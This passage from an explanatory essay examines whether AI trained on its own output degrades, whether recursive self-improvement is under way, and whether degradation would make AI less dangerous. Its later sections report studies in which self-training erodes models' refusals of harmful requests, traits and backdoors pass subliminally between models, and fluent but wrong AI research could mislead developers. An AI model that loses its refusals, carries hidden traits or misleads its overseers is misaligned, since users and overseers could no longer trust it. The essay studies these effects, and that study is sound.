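This is good evidence that a loop can improve for longer when its judge improves too, but this loop had outside help, because its judge started as a model that other researchers had trained to predict which answers people prefer. The second assumption was also wrong at first. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the pairs in the first round, it preferred the answer assembled from subtasks only 21 per cent of the time, though this later rose to 70–80 per cent. Language models also mark the open-ended tests, so some of the gain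 could come from preferences shared by the judge and the markers. The ten rounds amounted to only 150 training steps for the solver, fewer than Shafayat and colleagues ran before their model collapsed.

*RecurSE* (2026) reports similar results. A model that applied rubrics kept improving when its checker was trained alongside it, levelled off early when the checker was fixed, and collapsed when it was rewarded for agreeing with itself.

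In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model using its own judgments, with no new data or stronger teacher. They changed the rubric criteria during training to make them harder for the model to exploit. People preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. Self-judged training can therefore produce writing that people like better, at least for a time.

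### When people are the judge

People also select model output when they decide which pictures or answers to post. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies loops in which each model trains on the outputs that people chose from the previous model. It proves that such a loop moves towards whatever people like most.

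In the garden-bird example, the first model writes "robin" 30 per cent of the time. Suppose people choose from large batches of sentences and are twice as likely to pick one about a robin as one about any other bird. The odds of "robin" then double each round, so its share rises to 46 per cent after one round and 99.8 per cent after ten. If people preferred hoopoes that much instead, "hoopoe" would rise from 1 per cent to 91 per cent in ten rounds. Selection can therefore save a rare item that chance would probably have removed. In both cases, though, the model's output increasingly reflects which birds people like to read about rather than which birds visit the garden.

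*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows this drift in an image model trained on ten categories of small photographs. The model produced more and more aeroplanes, the favourite category. Adding real photographs brought the mix closer to the original proportions, but a limited number was not enough when someone deliberately manipulated the choices.

Whether this counts as getting worse depends on what the model is for. Someone who sells posters may be happy with a model that draws what customers like. For medical advice, the same process would favour answers that patients want to hear, and most patients could not tell whether those answers were right.

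### Work without a cheap check

Essays, business strategy and much of science lack a quick and reliable check, but for different reasons. An essay has no answer key, and its quality depends partly on what readers think of it. Developers can ask readers to rate essays, but this is slow, and readers may reward a confident style over a sound argument. A program can check some parts of an essay, such as whether a quotation is accurate, even if it cannot tell whether the argument is good.

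A strategy eventually succeeds or fails, but the result comes late and depends partly on luck. Reliably telling a strategy that works 60 per cent of the time from one that works 50 per cent takes nearly 400 trials of each. A company that enters one new market learns very little from the outcome. A simulation could supply thousands of outcomes, but the model would then learn what works in the simulation, including strategies that succeed only because of the simulation's mistakes.

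Experiments are an excellent external check in science, but many are slow and expensive. A model can propose a thousand drugs in a day, while a clinical trial of one can take years. If developers use the model's own ratings to choose which proposals to train it on in the meantime, the wrong theories it already rates highly may become more entrenched, like the wrong answer to question B.

The argument for decline is strongest in these areas, especially where the judge shares the model's mistakes. Some ability may carry over from tasks that are easier to check. In tests by Chu and colleagues, an earlier method based on majority voting raised a model's open-ended score by about three points, even though voting works only for questions with definite answers. If such transfer is small and the generation–verification gap has closed, further self-judged training is likely to bring no improvement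 or make the model worse.

Developers can still avoid releasing a worse model, because they need much less outside judgement to compare two versions than to train one. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots and vehicles, considers using judges outside the self-improvement loop to decide whether to keep a new version or return to the old one. For a model that writes essays, the judges could be a panel of readers who compare essays from both versions without knowing which version wrote which.

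## Is self-improvement the same as training on one's own output?

Premise 4 is that AI could improve itself only by learning from its own output. If this is false, a singularity would remain possible even if self-training always failed.

### Three kinds of loop

An AI company can use one model to help make the next in three ways. In an imitation loop, the new model learns to reproduce whatever the old one wrote. In a selection loop, the new model learns only from the old one's output that passed some test. In a research loop, the old model helps build a better system, for example by finding more efficient training methods, designing chips, collecting data or running experiments.

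In the garden-bird example, an imitation loop trains the next model on the old model's sentences, and the word "hoopoe" may disappear. A selection loop first discards sentences that contradict photographs of the garden. In a research loop, the old model might design a better camera, or find a training method that teaches a model about a rare bird from one sentence instead of ten. Its successor could then learn from the original human sentences and the new photographs without training on anything the old model wrote.

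| Loop | What the successor gets | What shows whether it is better | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The old model's output | Nothing in the loop | A copy at best |
| Selection | Output that passed a test | The test | Gains until the test has nothing more to teach |
| Research | Better methods, chips, data and experiments | Measurements of the new system | Depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find |

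Good's prediction concerns the research loop, since his ultraintelligent machine designs other machines. Zenil and colleagues point out that his argument also depends on a second level of feedback, in which a better system is better at making improvements. For example, a model that gets better at designing training methods can use that skill in the next round of training. A model that trains on its best poems may write better poems, but this doesn't help anyone design the next round.

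Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim. Suppose a model finds a way to train equally good models with half the computing power. The company can then train a better model on the same human text with the same computing budget, without the degradation caused by training on model output.

The loops still affect one another. A model trained on data that had lost a lot of information would probably be a worse researcher. Companies also use selection loops to train models for research, for instance by rewarding code that runs correctly. The experiments on self-training therefore help to predict how good a model can become at research, but they cannot rule out that it will find improvements.

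### What Zenil's paper claimed in January and in September

The paper behind Hackaday's article first appeared in January 2026, and by September Zenil and colleagues had changed its main claim.

The earlier text assumed that an AI nearing a singularity would depend less and less on human data, so the outside share of its training data would approach zero. It derived from this the same two kinds of damage seen in the bell-curve loop, a loss of variety and an average that drifts away from the truth. It concluded that a singularity reached through "fully autonomous recursive density matching", an imitation loop run without outside help, was mathematically incompatible with sustained growth.

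Even then, the paper made an exception for systems with fixed rules or an outside test, such as AlphaZero. It argued that these systems can learn from their own output because their test is perfect, and that no perfect test exists for open-ended tasks. But the eigenvalue experiment by Feng and colleagues showed that a test can help even when it is far from perfect.

The September version corrects two claims. The first was that a loop needs some fixed minimum share of outside data in every generation. As the mixture formula showed, the share can fall towards zero without causing collapse if the corrections from outside data add up to enough over time. The earlier result about wandering averages still holds if every generation makes errors of the same size. With outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 100 generations of equal, unrelated errors leave an expected squared error about 34 times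 that of one generation, compared with 100 times without outside data. A shrinking share is safe only if the errors shrink too, for instance because the samples get larger.

The second correction concerns the remedy. The earlier text suggested that a system could escape the limits on ordinary models by looking for the programs or causes behind its data. According to the revised text, the data-processing inequality applies to these systems too, so they can at most make better use of the information already in the data.

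The remaining claim is that matching one's own distribution "is not itself an improvement operator", meaning that it does not reliably make a system better. An imitation loop may stand still, drift or decline, and none of these is an intelligence explosion. This claim is much easier to defend than the January one, and it is testable. Zenil and colleagues say it would count against them if a system that only imitated its own output, with no independent tests, kept making discoveries that outsiders could verify.

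They argue that AI also needs "symbolic model synthesis", which means building an explicit explanation, such as a program or an equation, then working out its consequences and testing them. The paper's title says the singularity is not near without it. But they define the term so broadly that it would include a neural network that writes a program, runs it and revises it after a failure. They write in the abstract that recent systems, including Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, already use such methods. The title therefore gives less reason to expect a long wait than it seems to, and the paper gives no date or probability for a singularity.

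### Working without people and without correction

The January argument assumed that a more independent AI would receive less correction from the world. The revised paper treats independence and lack of correction as separate, since an AI that runs its own laboratory still gets measurements that can prove it wrong. A system becomes closed when its training examples, tests and evidence all come from the same family of models. A company with thousands of employees could therefore run a closed loop if they all accepted the model's own grades.

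A more capable system might even become more open, because it could choose better experiments. If two theories predict the same result for an experiment, repeating it can't tell them apart. A system that can find a case where their predictions differ gets more information from each measurement. This would be positive feedback that is missing when a model trains only on its own text.

Zenil and colleagues tested this on a small scale. A learner had to work out which short program had produced a sequence of ones and zeros, then predict how the sequence would continue. In the closed version, the learner used evidence it had generated itself. In the other two versions, an independent check supplied reliable observations, at random points in one and at points the learner chose in the other.

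| Version | Agreement with its own evidence | Accuracy on the outside test | Found the exact program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 100% | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| Checks at random points | 100% | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| Checks at chosen points | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The closed learner agreed perfectly with its own evidence but had learned almost nothing about the sequence, since guessing would score about 50 per cent. Choosing the points also cut the average number of rounds needed to find the program from 7.25 to 5.04. The task was much easier than real science, though, because the learner searched a limited set of short programs that was sure to include the right one, and scientists have no such list of theories.

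Using a different model as the checker may not open the loop enough. Zenil and colleagues compared the errors that 26 versions of language models made when predicting digits. Part of the error had a correlation of 0.47 within a family of models and 0.29 between families. They call this test exploratory, but it suggests that even models from different companies share some mistakes.

### How much AI research AI now does

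Even if a research loop is possible, it matters less if it barely works in practice. In September and November 2026, OpenAI published two reports, both called *Research acceleration*, about its own use of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the November figures. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help an estimated 46 per cent of the time in October, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

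OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The increase understates the agents' progress if researchers gave them harder tasks as they improved, and overstates it if researchers learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

According to the September report, by mid-August agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people still set the priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than before, though it also had much more computing power.

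When asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, so the agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. The company's progress would speed up by less if it also depends on computing power, which the agents also use.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power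 for training did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the test results, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of publicly available models were becoming harder to measure.

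Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory's own index of ability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

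The October report and Kavukcuoglu's statement may both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace. AI would then account for much of the progress without speeding it up. Something may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more generous in an interview than the laboratory had been in a formal report.

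### The same evidence, two forecasts

The forecasting group AI Futures Project updated its predictions five days after METR published its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is roughly the result of treating 80 per cent of a doubling as 2 to the power of 0.8. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one of them. Before the update, even the most bullish of them had given this only a 50 per cent chance before 2029.

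A single report whose best evidence is secret is a weak basis for such a large change, even if METR's judgement is sound. The forecasters' record is also mixed. *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario from 2025, predicted how AI would develop over the following years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. The forecasters had overestimated the pace, but by less than many critics would have expected.

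The writer Ramez Naam thinks tests exaggerate what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. One common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. Projections from test scores put this at 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Naam says this is 133 times the figure he derives from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes).

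These lengths are hard to compare because success in an office depends on more than ability. Suppose a quarter of requests are impossible, for example because the agent lacks permission to open a file. No agent could then reach 80 per cent, even on one-minute tasks. Naam discusses this among the objections to his analysis. Impossible tasks would affect the 50 per cent level less, and OpenAI's success rate of 46 per cent suggests that its agents come close to that level on tasks of two to four hours. But unclear instructions and missing permissions also slow real research, so Naam has good reason to distrust forecasts that ignore them.

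### What continued progress shows

Since 2023, developers have trained on a web with more and more AI text, added synthetic data on purpose, and produced better models roughly every few months. This is evidence against the strong version of the argument, that models get worse whenever they train on model output. At the very least, the losses from AI text have so far been smaller than the gains from everything else.

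Progress alone does not prove that those losses are zero. If better methods and more computing power would have raised a model's score by 10 points in a year, but AI text in its data lowered it by 2, people would see only a gain of 8. Experiments in which the training loop itself led to improvement, such as AlphaZero's games against itself, are more direct evidence against the strong version.

The scores also cover some abilities better than others. Most tests need questions with clear answers, and those are also the questions for which developers can build reliable checks. A model could get better at mathematics and programming every year while forgetting rare facts or writing in a narrower range of styles, and its overall score would still rise. To find this kind of loss, researchers would have to test successive models on rare facts from the same set of old sources.

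Past progress also doesn't refute the weak version, which is that models decline unless something prevents it. Companies have kept their human data and built external checks, so they have never tried training models without these safeguards. And people have done much of the research so far, so a better model isn't necessarily evidence that AI improved itself.

### Reasons to doubt a singularity without any degradation

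Refuting the degradation argument does not prove that a singularity will happen. AI might improve for a while and then level off, as in Vinge's plateau scenario, or keep improving at a steady pace. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a careful case against the prediction that self-improving machines will get smarter at an accelerating rate until they far surpass people. He says such growth would be extraordinary and that its proponents have not yet offered evidence strong enough to support it. His argument does not depend on models learning from their own text.

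One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A research loop slows down if the work gets harder faster than the AI gets better at it. The table shows how long later steps would take if AI did all the research, its research speed doubled with each step, and the first step took 12 months.

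| Work for each step, compared with the last | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months | Explosion |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Steady doubling |
| 3 times as much | 18 months | 27 months | 61 months | Slowdown |

In the first row, the steps get shorter so fast that infinitely many of them would fit into four years. Real limits would end the process long before that, but a lot of improvement could happen first.

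Someone who expects a singularity can use the chip figures to answer Thorstad. Density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. If each doubling had also made the researchers twice as fast, progress would have accelerated explosively.

Thorstad also doubts that better components make a system proportionally smarter, which gives him a reply to this. A chip with twice as many transistors does not make an engineer, or an AI, twice as good at designing chips. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while ability at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting has grown roughly linearly.

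The strength of this reply depends on the units used to measure improvement. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in those odds. Nobody knows which scale matters for research, where a slightly better idea may be worth almost nothing or a great deal.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If AI makes most of a job faster, the parts it can't speed up limit the overall pace. Suppose 30 per cent of research time goes on things AI cannot accelerate, such as waiting for experiments to finish. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would go only 3.3 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, a company would get a speed-up of 1.7 if AI did 41 per cent of the work instantly and none of the rest. OpenAI likewise expects the hardest tasks to automate to become the main limits, and says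 that computing power may become more important too. Thorstad adds that resources have physical limits, which matters for a loop that needs ever more chips and electricity.

METR's assessment is the most direct reply from 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding of no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Lorica describes the finding more cautiously, as no obvious bottleneck over the next year. The finding is serious evidence against an immediate stall, but it is little evidence against a limit that appears only after several more doublings. Thorstad's argument concerns growth that has to continue for much longer than a year.

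Another reply is that the number of AI researchers can be increased faster than the number of human ones. Training 18 times as many chip engineers took decades, but a company can start 18 times as many agents as soon as it has the computers to run them. The main constraint would then shift from a shortage of researchers towards a shortage of computers, because experiments need the same chips as the agents.

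Naam combines several of these doubts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each gain produces a further gain only a tenth to a fifth as large. A 10 per cent improvement would then lead to another 1 or 2 per cent, then much less, and the total would never exceed 12.5 per cent. Naam published this before METR's assessment and says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

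METR's estimate does not settle the matter, because it measures how much AI helps now, not how quickly that help is growing. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and that figure stays constant, progress will be faster than before but won't explode. An explosion requires each new model to raise the figure by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. The most useful indicator would be how much this figure changes from one model to the next, especially if outsiders could check it and account for growth in staff and computing power.

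## Would degradation make AI less dangerous?

Degradation would make AI safe only if all of a model's abilities got worse together, developers replaced the old model with the worse one, and only superhuman AI could do serious harm. Some people find the prediction of decline reassuring because AI that got worse with each generation would never outsmart humanity. That reassurance is premature at best, since AI abilities are still rising.

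### Some abilities would outlast others

Medical knowledge, hacking skill and fluent writing decline at different rates in closed loops, so a worse model isn't simply a weaker one. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, notes that language models can stay fluent while they lose facts.

A degraded medical model that still writes readable reports is more dangerous than one that writes gibberish, which doctors would stop reading. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. They trained each later generation on the same real X-rays, paired with reports written by the previous generation. After four generations the reports were still about 68 words long, but their combined vocabulary had shrunk from 8,186 words to 94.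 The rate of false reassurance, where a report found nothing urgent despite a serious condition, rose from 13.3 to 40.3 per cent.

The paper's exact rates should be treated with caution because two of them are hard to reconcile: 95 per cent of the last generation's reports described the X-ray as normal, and 95 per cent described a collapsed lung. The study also used a closed loop, in which no doctor corrected the reports.

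The abilities most likely to survive are those whose results are easy to check externally, and some of these are dangerous. A model can practise hacking much as it practises programming, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails. There is no such test for whether breaking in was a good idea, so a company could end up with a model that gets better at hacking while its judgement gets worse.

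### Refusals fade while scores rise

Developers tune chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as help with a weapon. Refusing a request is separate from knowing how to fulfill it, since a model that has learned chemistry can use it for both harmful and harmless requests. Several studies have tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests after it trains itself.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined models from Absolute Zero, the system that sets its own programming problems. After self-training, these models were better at code and mathematics but gave fewer safe answers. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps, safety declined gradually throughout, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level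 before self-training.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three small models that refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training, the models reasoned better but refused only about 70 to 75 per cent. This is probably because the reward depended only on the task, so nothing stopped training from altering the weights that produce refusals. Rare solutions to mathematics problems can disappear in the same way.

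The loss is preventable, at least in these models. Liu and colleagues identified the internal features most responsible for refusals, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, and penalised changes to them during training. The models still refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests, and their reasoning improved about as much as before. The method also caused some excess caution. For one model, the researchers report only that it refused fewer than 18 per cent of harmless requests.

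In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher saw a question followed by a fixed cue, such as the word "Excellent", and the student learned to make the same predictions without the cue. The updated student then became the next teacher. The 20 training questions were all harmful, and the models at first refused them or answered safely.

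When the teacher wrote the training answers, compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 31 to 97 per cent in one model and from 26 to 94 per cent in another. These are worst-case figures, taken from the point in training when each model was most harmful. The models' performance on mathematics and on following instructions stayed intact. Larger models were affected more than smaller ones. The cue "Do not help with my request" did not have this effect. Random harmless questions did not cause it, though a targeted search found harmless questions that did.

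An agent can become less safe even when its weights are fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent with 480 billion weights save strategies from earlier tasks and read them before starting new ones. The share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. Telling it to treat the saved strategies as reference material, not rules, raised that share to only 66.9 per cent.

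All these tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, not whether it pursues harm unprompted, so they are mainly evidence about misuse by people. But they do contradict the comforting argument's assumption that ability and safety move together, since in these tests the two moved in opposite directions.

### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

Having people read the synthetic data and remove anything objectionable may not keep a self-training loop safe. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one model's trait can pass to another through data that never mentions the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

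Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment to find out how subliminal learning works. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining number sequences. The student was a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction to love the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was. For many animals, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than the original model did.

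The researchers argue that the instruction pushes the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which makes "cat" a more likely answer and slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The student has the same internal structure, so learning to match the numbers pushes its activity in nearly the same direction, and the student picks up the preference for cats too. When the researchers reset that one direction in the trained student, more than half of the effect disappeared.

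The explanation also accounts for the main condition for transfer, which is that the teacher and student mostly need to start from the same base model or closely matched ones. A different model represents cats and numbers differently, so training on the same lists changes it in a different way.

Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and the effect was much weaker in one of the models. Blank and colleagues saw the effect only when they trained a small set of added weights, not when they adjusted all the weights, so the risk in full-scale training is uncertain.

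Later studies have widened the range of what can pass between models. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes picked up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, in tests that included preferences for 30 colours. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can pass through a judge model's scores without the student training on the judge's text, though this happened in only some of the 48 combinations tested. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the effect beyond text and cites earlier evidence that backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) can also transfer.

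A self-training loop can easily meet the condition about base models. In STaR, for example, every round fine-tuned the original GPT-J on reasoning that a descendant of GPT-J had written. Subliminal learning could pass on a helpful trait just as well as a harmful one, so it does not imply that traits get worse. But a successor could lose a rare word such as "hoopoe" and still inherit its predecessor's odd preferences, and reading the training text would not reveal them.

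### The old model still exists

If a new model is worse than the last and developers keep using the old one, any danger the old one posed remains. Someone planning an attack would also choose the most capable model available, even an older one, and developers cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Degradation would reduce this danger only if everyone with a better old model gave it up.

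Developers might also not notice that a new model is worse. In another of the medical experiments, He and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients and then on its own versions of them. The number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456, which would be an improvement by a standard measure of variety. But many of the new words were unrelated to medicine, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5 per cent rarer.

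Two physicians edited 100 hospital discharge summaries from four generations of a model until they were fit to use. They rewrote about 57 per cent of the first generation's text and about 88 per cent of the text from the last two generations. A degraded model is therefore most likely to go unnoticed where no expert reads its output, and its lower quality would do harm there.

### Rare knowledge and uncommon usage

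Degradation can cause harm even if a model gets worse only at rare cases. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, a model that stops recognizing it will miss every patient who has it, but its average accuracy will fall by only 0.1 percentage points, which few tests would detect.

The same reasoning applies to languages with few speakers, regional words and local customs. If a village has its own name for the hoopoe and chatbots never use it, people who write with chatbots may use it less, and it will then appear even less often in later models' training data. This extrapolates from experiments on rare words and facts, but the mechanism is the same. Larger groups can also become underrepresented. He and colleagues found that the share of synthetic chest X-rays showing women fell from 47 to 31 per cent over four generations.

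Copying can also preserve knowledge for too long. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained chains of models on 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between generations. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights remembered more when the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed. A confident but outdated answer about the recommended dose of a drug may be more dangerous than no answer.

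Le also uses Rogers' paradox, an idea from the study of cultural evolution, to consider where new knowledge comes from. Suppose a correct answer is worth £10 and finding it out costs £2, a net gain of £8. Asking a model costs nothing, so people prefer to ask as long as it is right more than 80 per cent of the time. But people who stop investigating also stop producing the evidence that later models need, so models become less reliable. People stop switching to models once accuracy falls to 80 per cent, when they are no better off than if the models did not exist. People who check answers, and investigate when an answer fails, can avoid this outcome if checking is cheap enough.

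### Harm from systems that people trust too much

The £10 example assumes that people know how often the model is wrong. If they overestimate its accuracy, they will keep relying on it after it has become so inaccurate that they would do better to find out for themselves.

Mistakes do harm when nobody catches them, so the harm depends on how much people trust a system as well as how often it is wrong. Suppose a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and people check 80 per cent of its answers and catch every error in those. Errors then get through in 1 per cent of cases. If a better system is wrong 2 per cent of the time but people check 20 per cent of its answers, errors get through in 1.6 per cent of cases. If that system degrades until it is wrong 4 per cent of the time and people still check 20 per cent of its answers, the figure doubles to 3.2 per cent.

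In one extreme fictional scenario, a company replaces its architects with a chatbot that designs attractive but badly planned flats. Investors cover the company's losses, other industries follow, and the few remaining experts spend their time correcting the machines' mistakes. With fewer experts to learn from, the AI gets worse. Eventually, an AI warning system mistakes balloons for nuclear missiles and starts a war.

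The scenario's author considers it very unlikely. Much of the public already distrusts technology companies and would probably demand regulation long before that point, and investors might stop covering the losses. The scenario also depends on a few rich people controlling both politics and the media. However, it requires much less capable AI than a takeover by superintelligence does, and it could happen even if the AI were entirely well-meaning.

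*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), considers somewhat more capable systems, which are slightly better than people in some fields but cannot improve themselves rapidly. It argues that such systems could still cause a catastrophe if people respond badly, for instance by ignoring early deaths or dropping a safety method because it adds 2 per cent to costs. One of its real examples is a bug at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a reward, so that training favoured the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The team was asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. The bug is good evidence that capable people make basic mistakes, but it does not come close to showing that such mistakes would add up to a catastrophe.

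The essay also describes the researcher John Wentworth's argument that developers may be misled if they use early AI to work out how to control stronger AI. If the early AI's research reads well but is wrong, they may believe they have solved the problem and build the stronger system. This mistake would be easier to make if AI declined unevenly, losing accuracy but not fluency.

A reader of the essay objected that without recursive self-improvement, a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely. AI research needs working chip factories, laboratories and software, so a smaller disaster would probably stop the research before it led to one that kills everyone. The reader imagined an internet so full of scams, faulty code and machine-written text that people return to paper and go to libraries for clean training data. That would be a serious loss, but people would survive it and could rebuild.

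### What a slowdown would buy

The best reason to take some comfort from decline is that slower progress would give people more time to respond. In scenarios of rapid takeover, AI becomes unmanageable before people can react. Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass and enforce a new rule. If a better generation of AI appears every three months, six arrive in that time, compared with one if they appear every 18 months. A slowdown would also give researchers more time to study failures in weaker systems and fix them before stronger ones arrive.

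Unreliable AI would also be less likely to complete a long plan. If a plan has 100 steps and each works 99 per cent of the time, the whole plan succeeds 37 per cent of the time. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, that falls to 0.6 per cent. This unreliability is good protection against a plot that must work at the first attempt, but much weaker protection against fraud or hacking, where an attacker can easily try again. In 100 independent attempts, the less reliable plan would have a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

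The amount of extra time would depend on what caused the slowdown. If poor training data were holding AI back, a company could end the slowdown by going back to its archive of human data or building a better external check. Chips and training methods might have kept improving in the meantime, so abilities could then rise suddenly.
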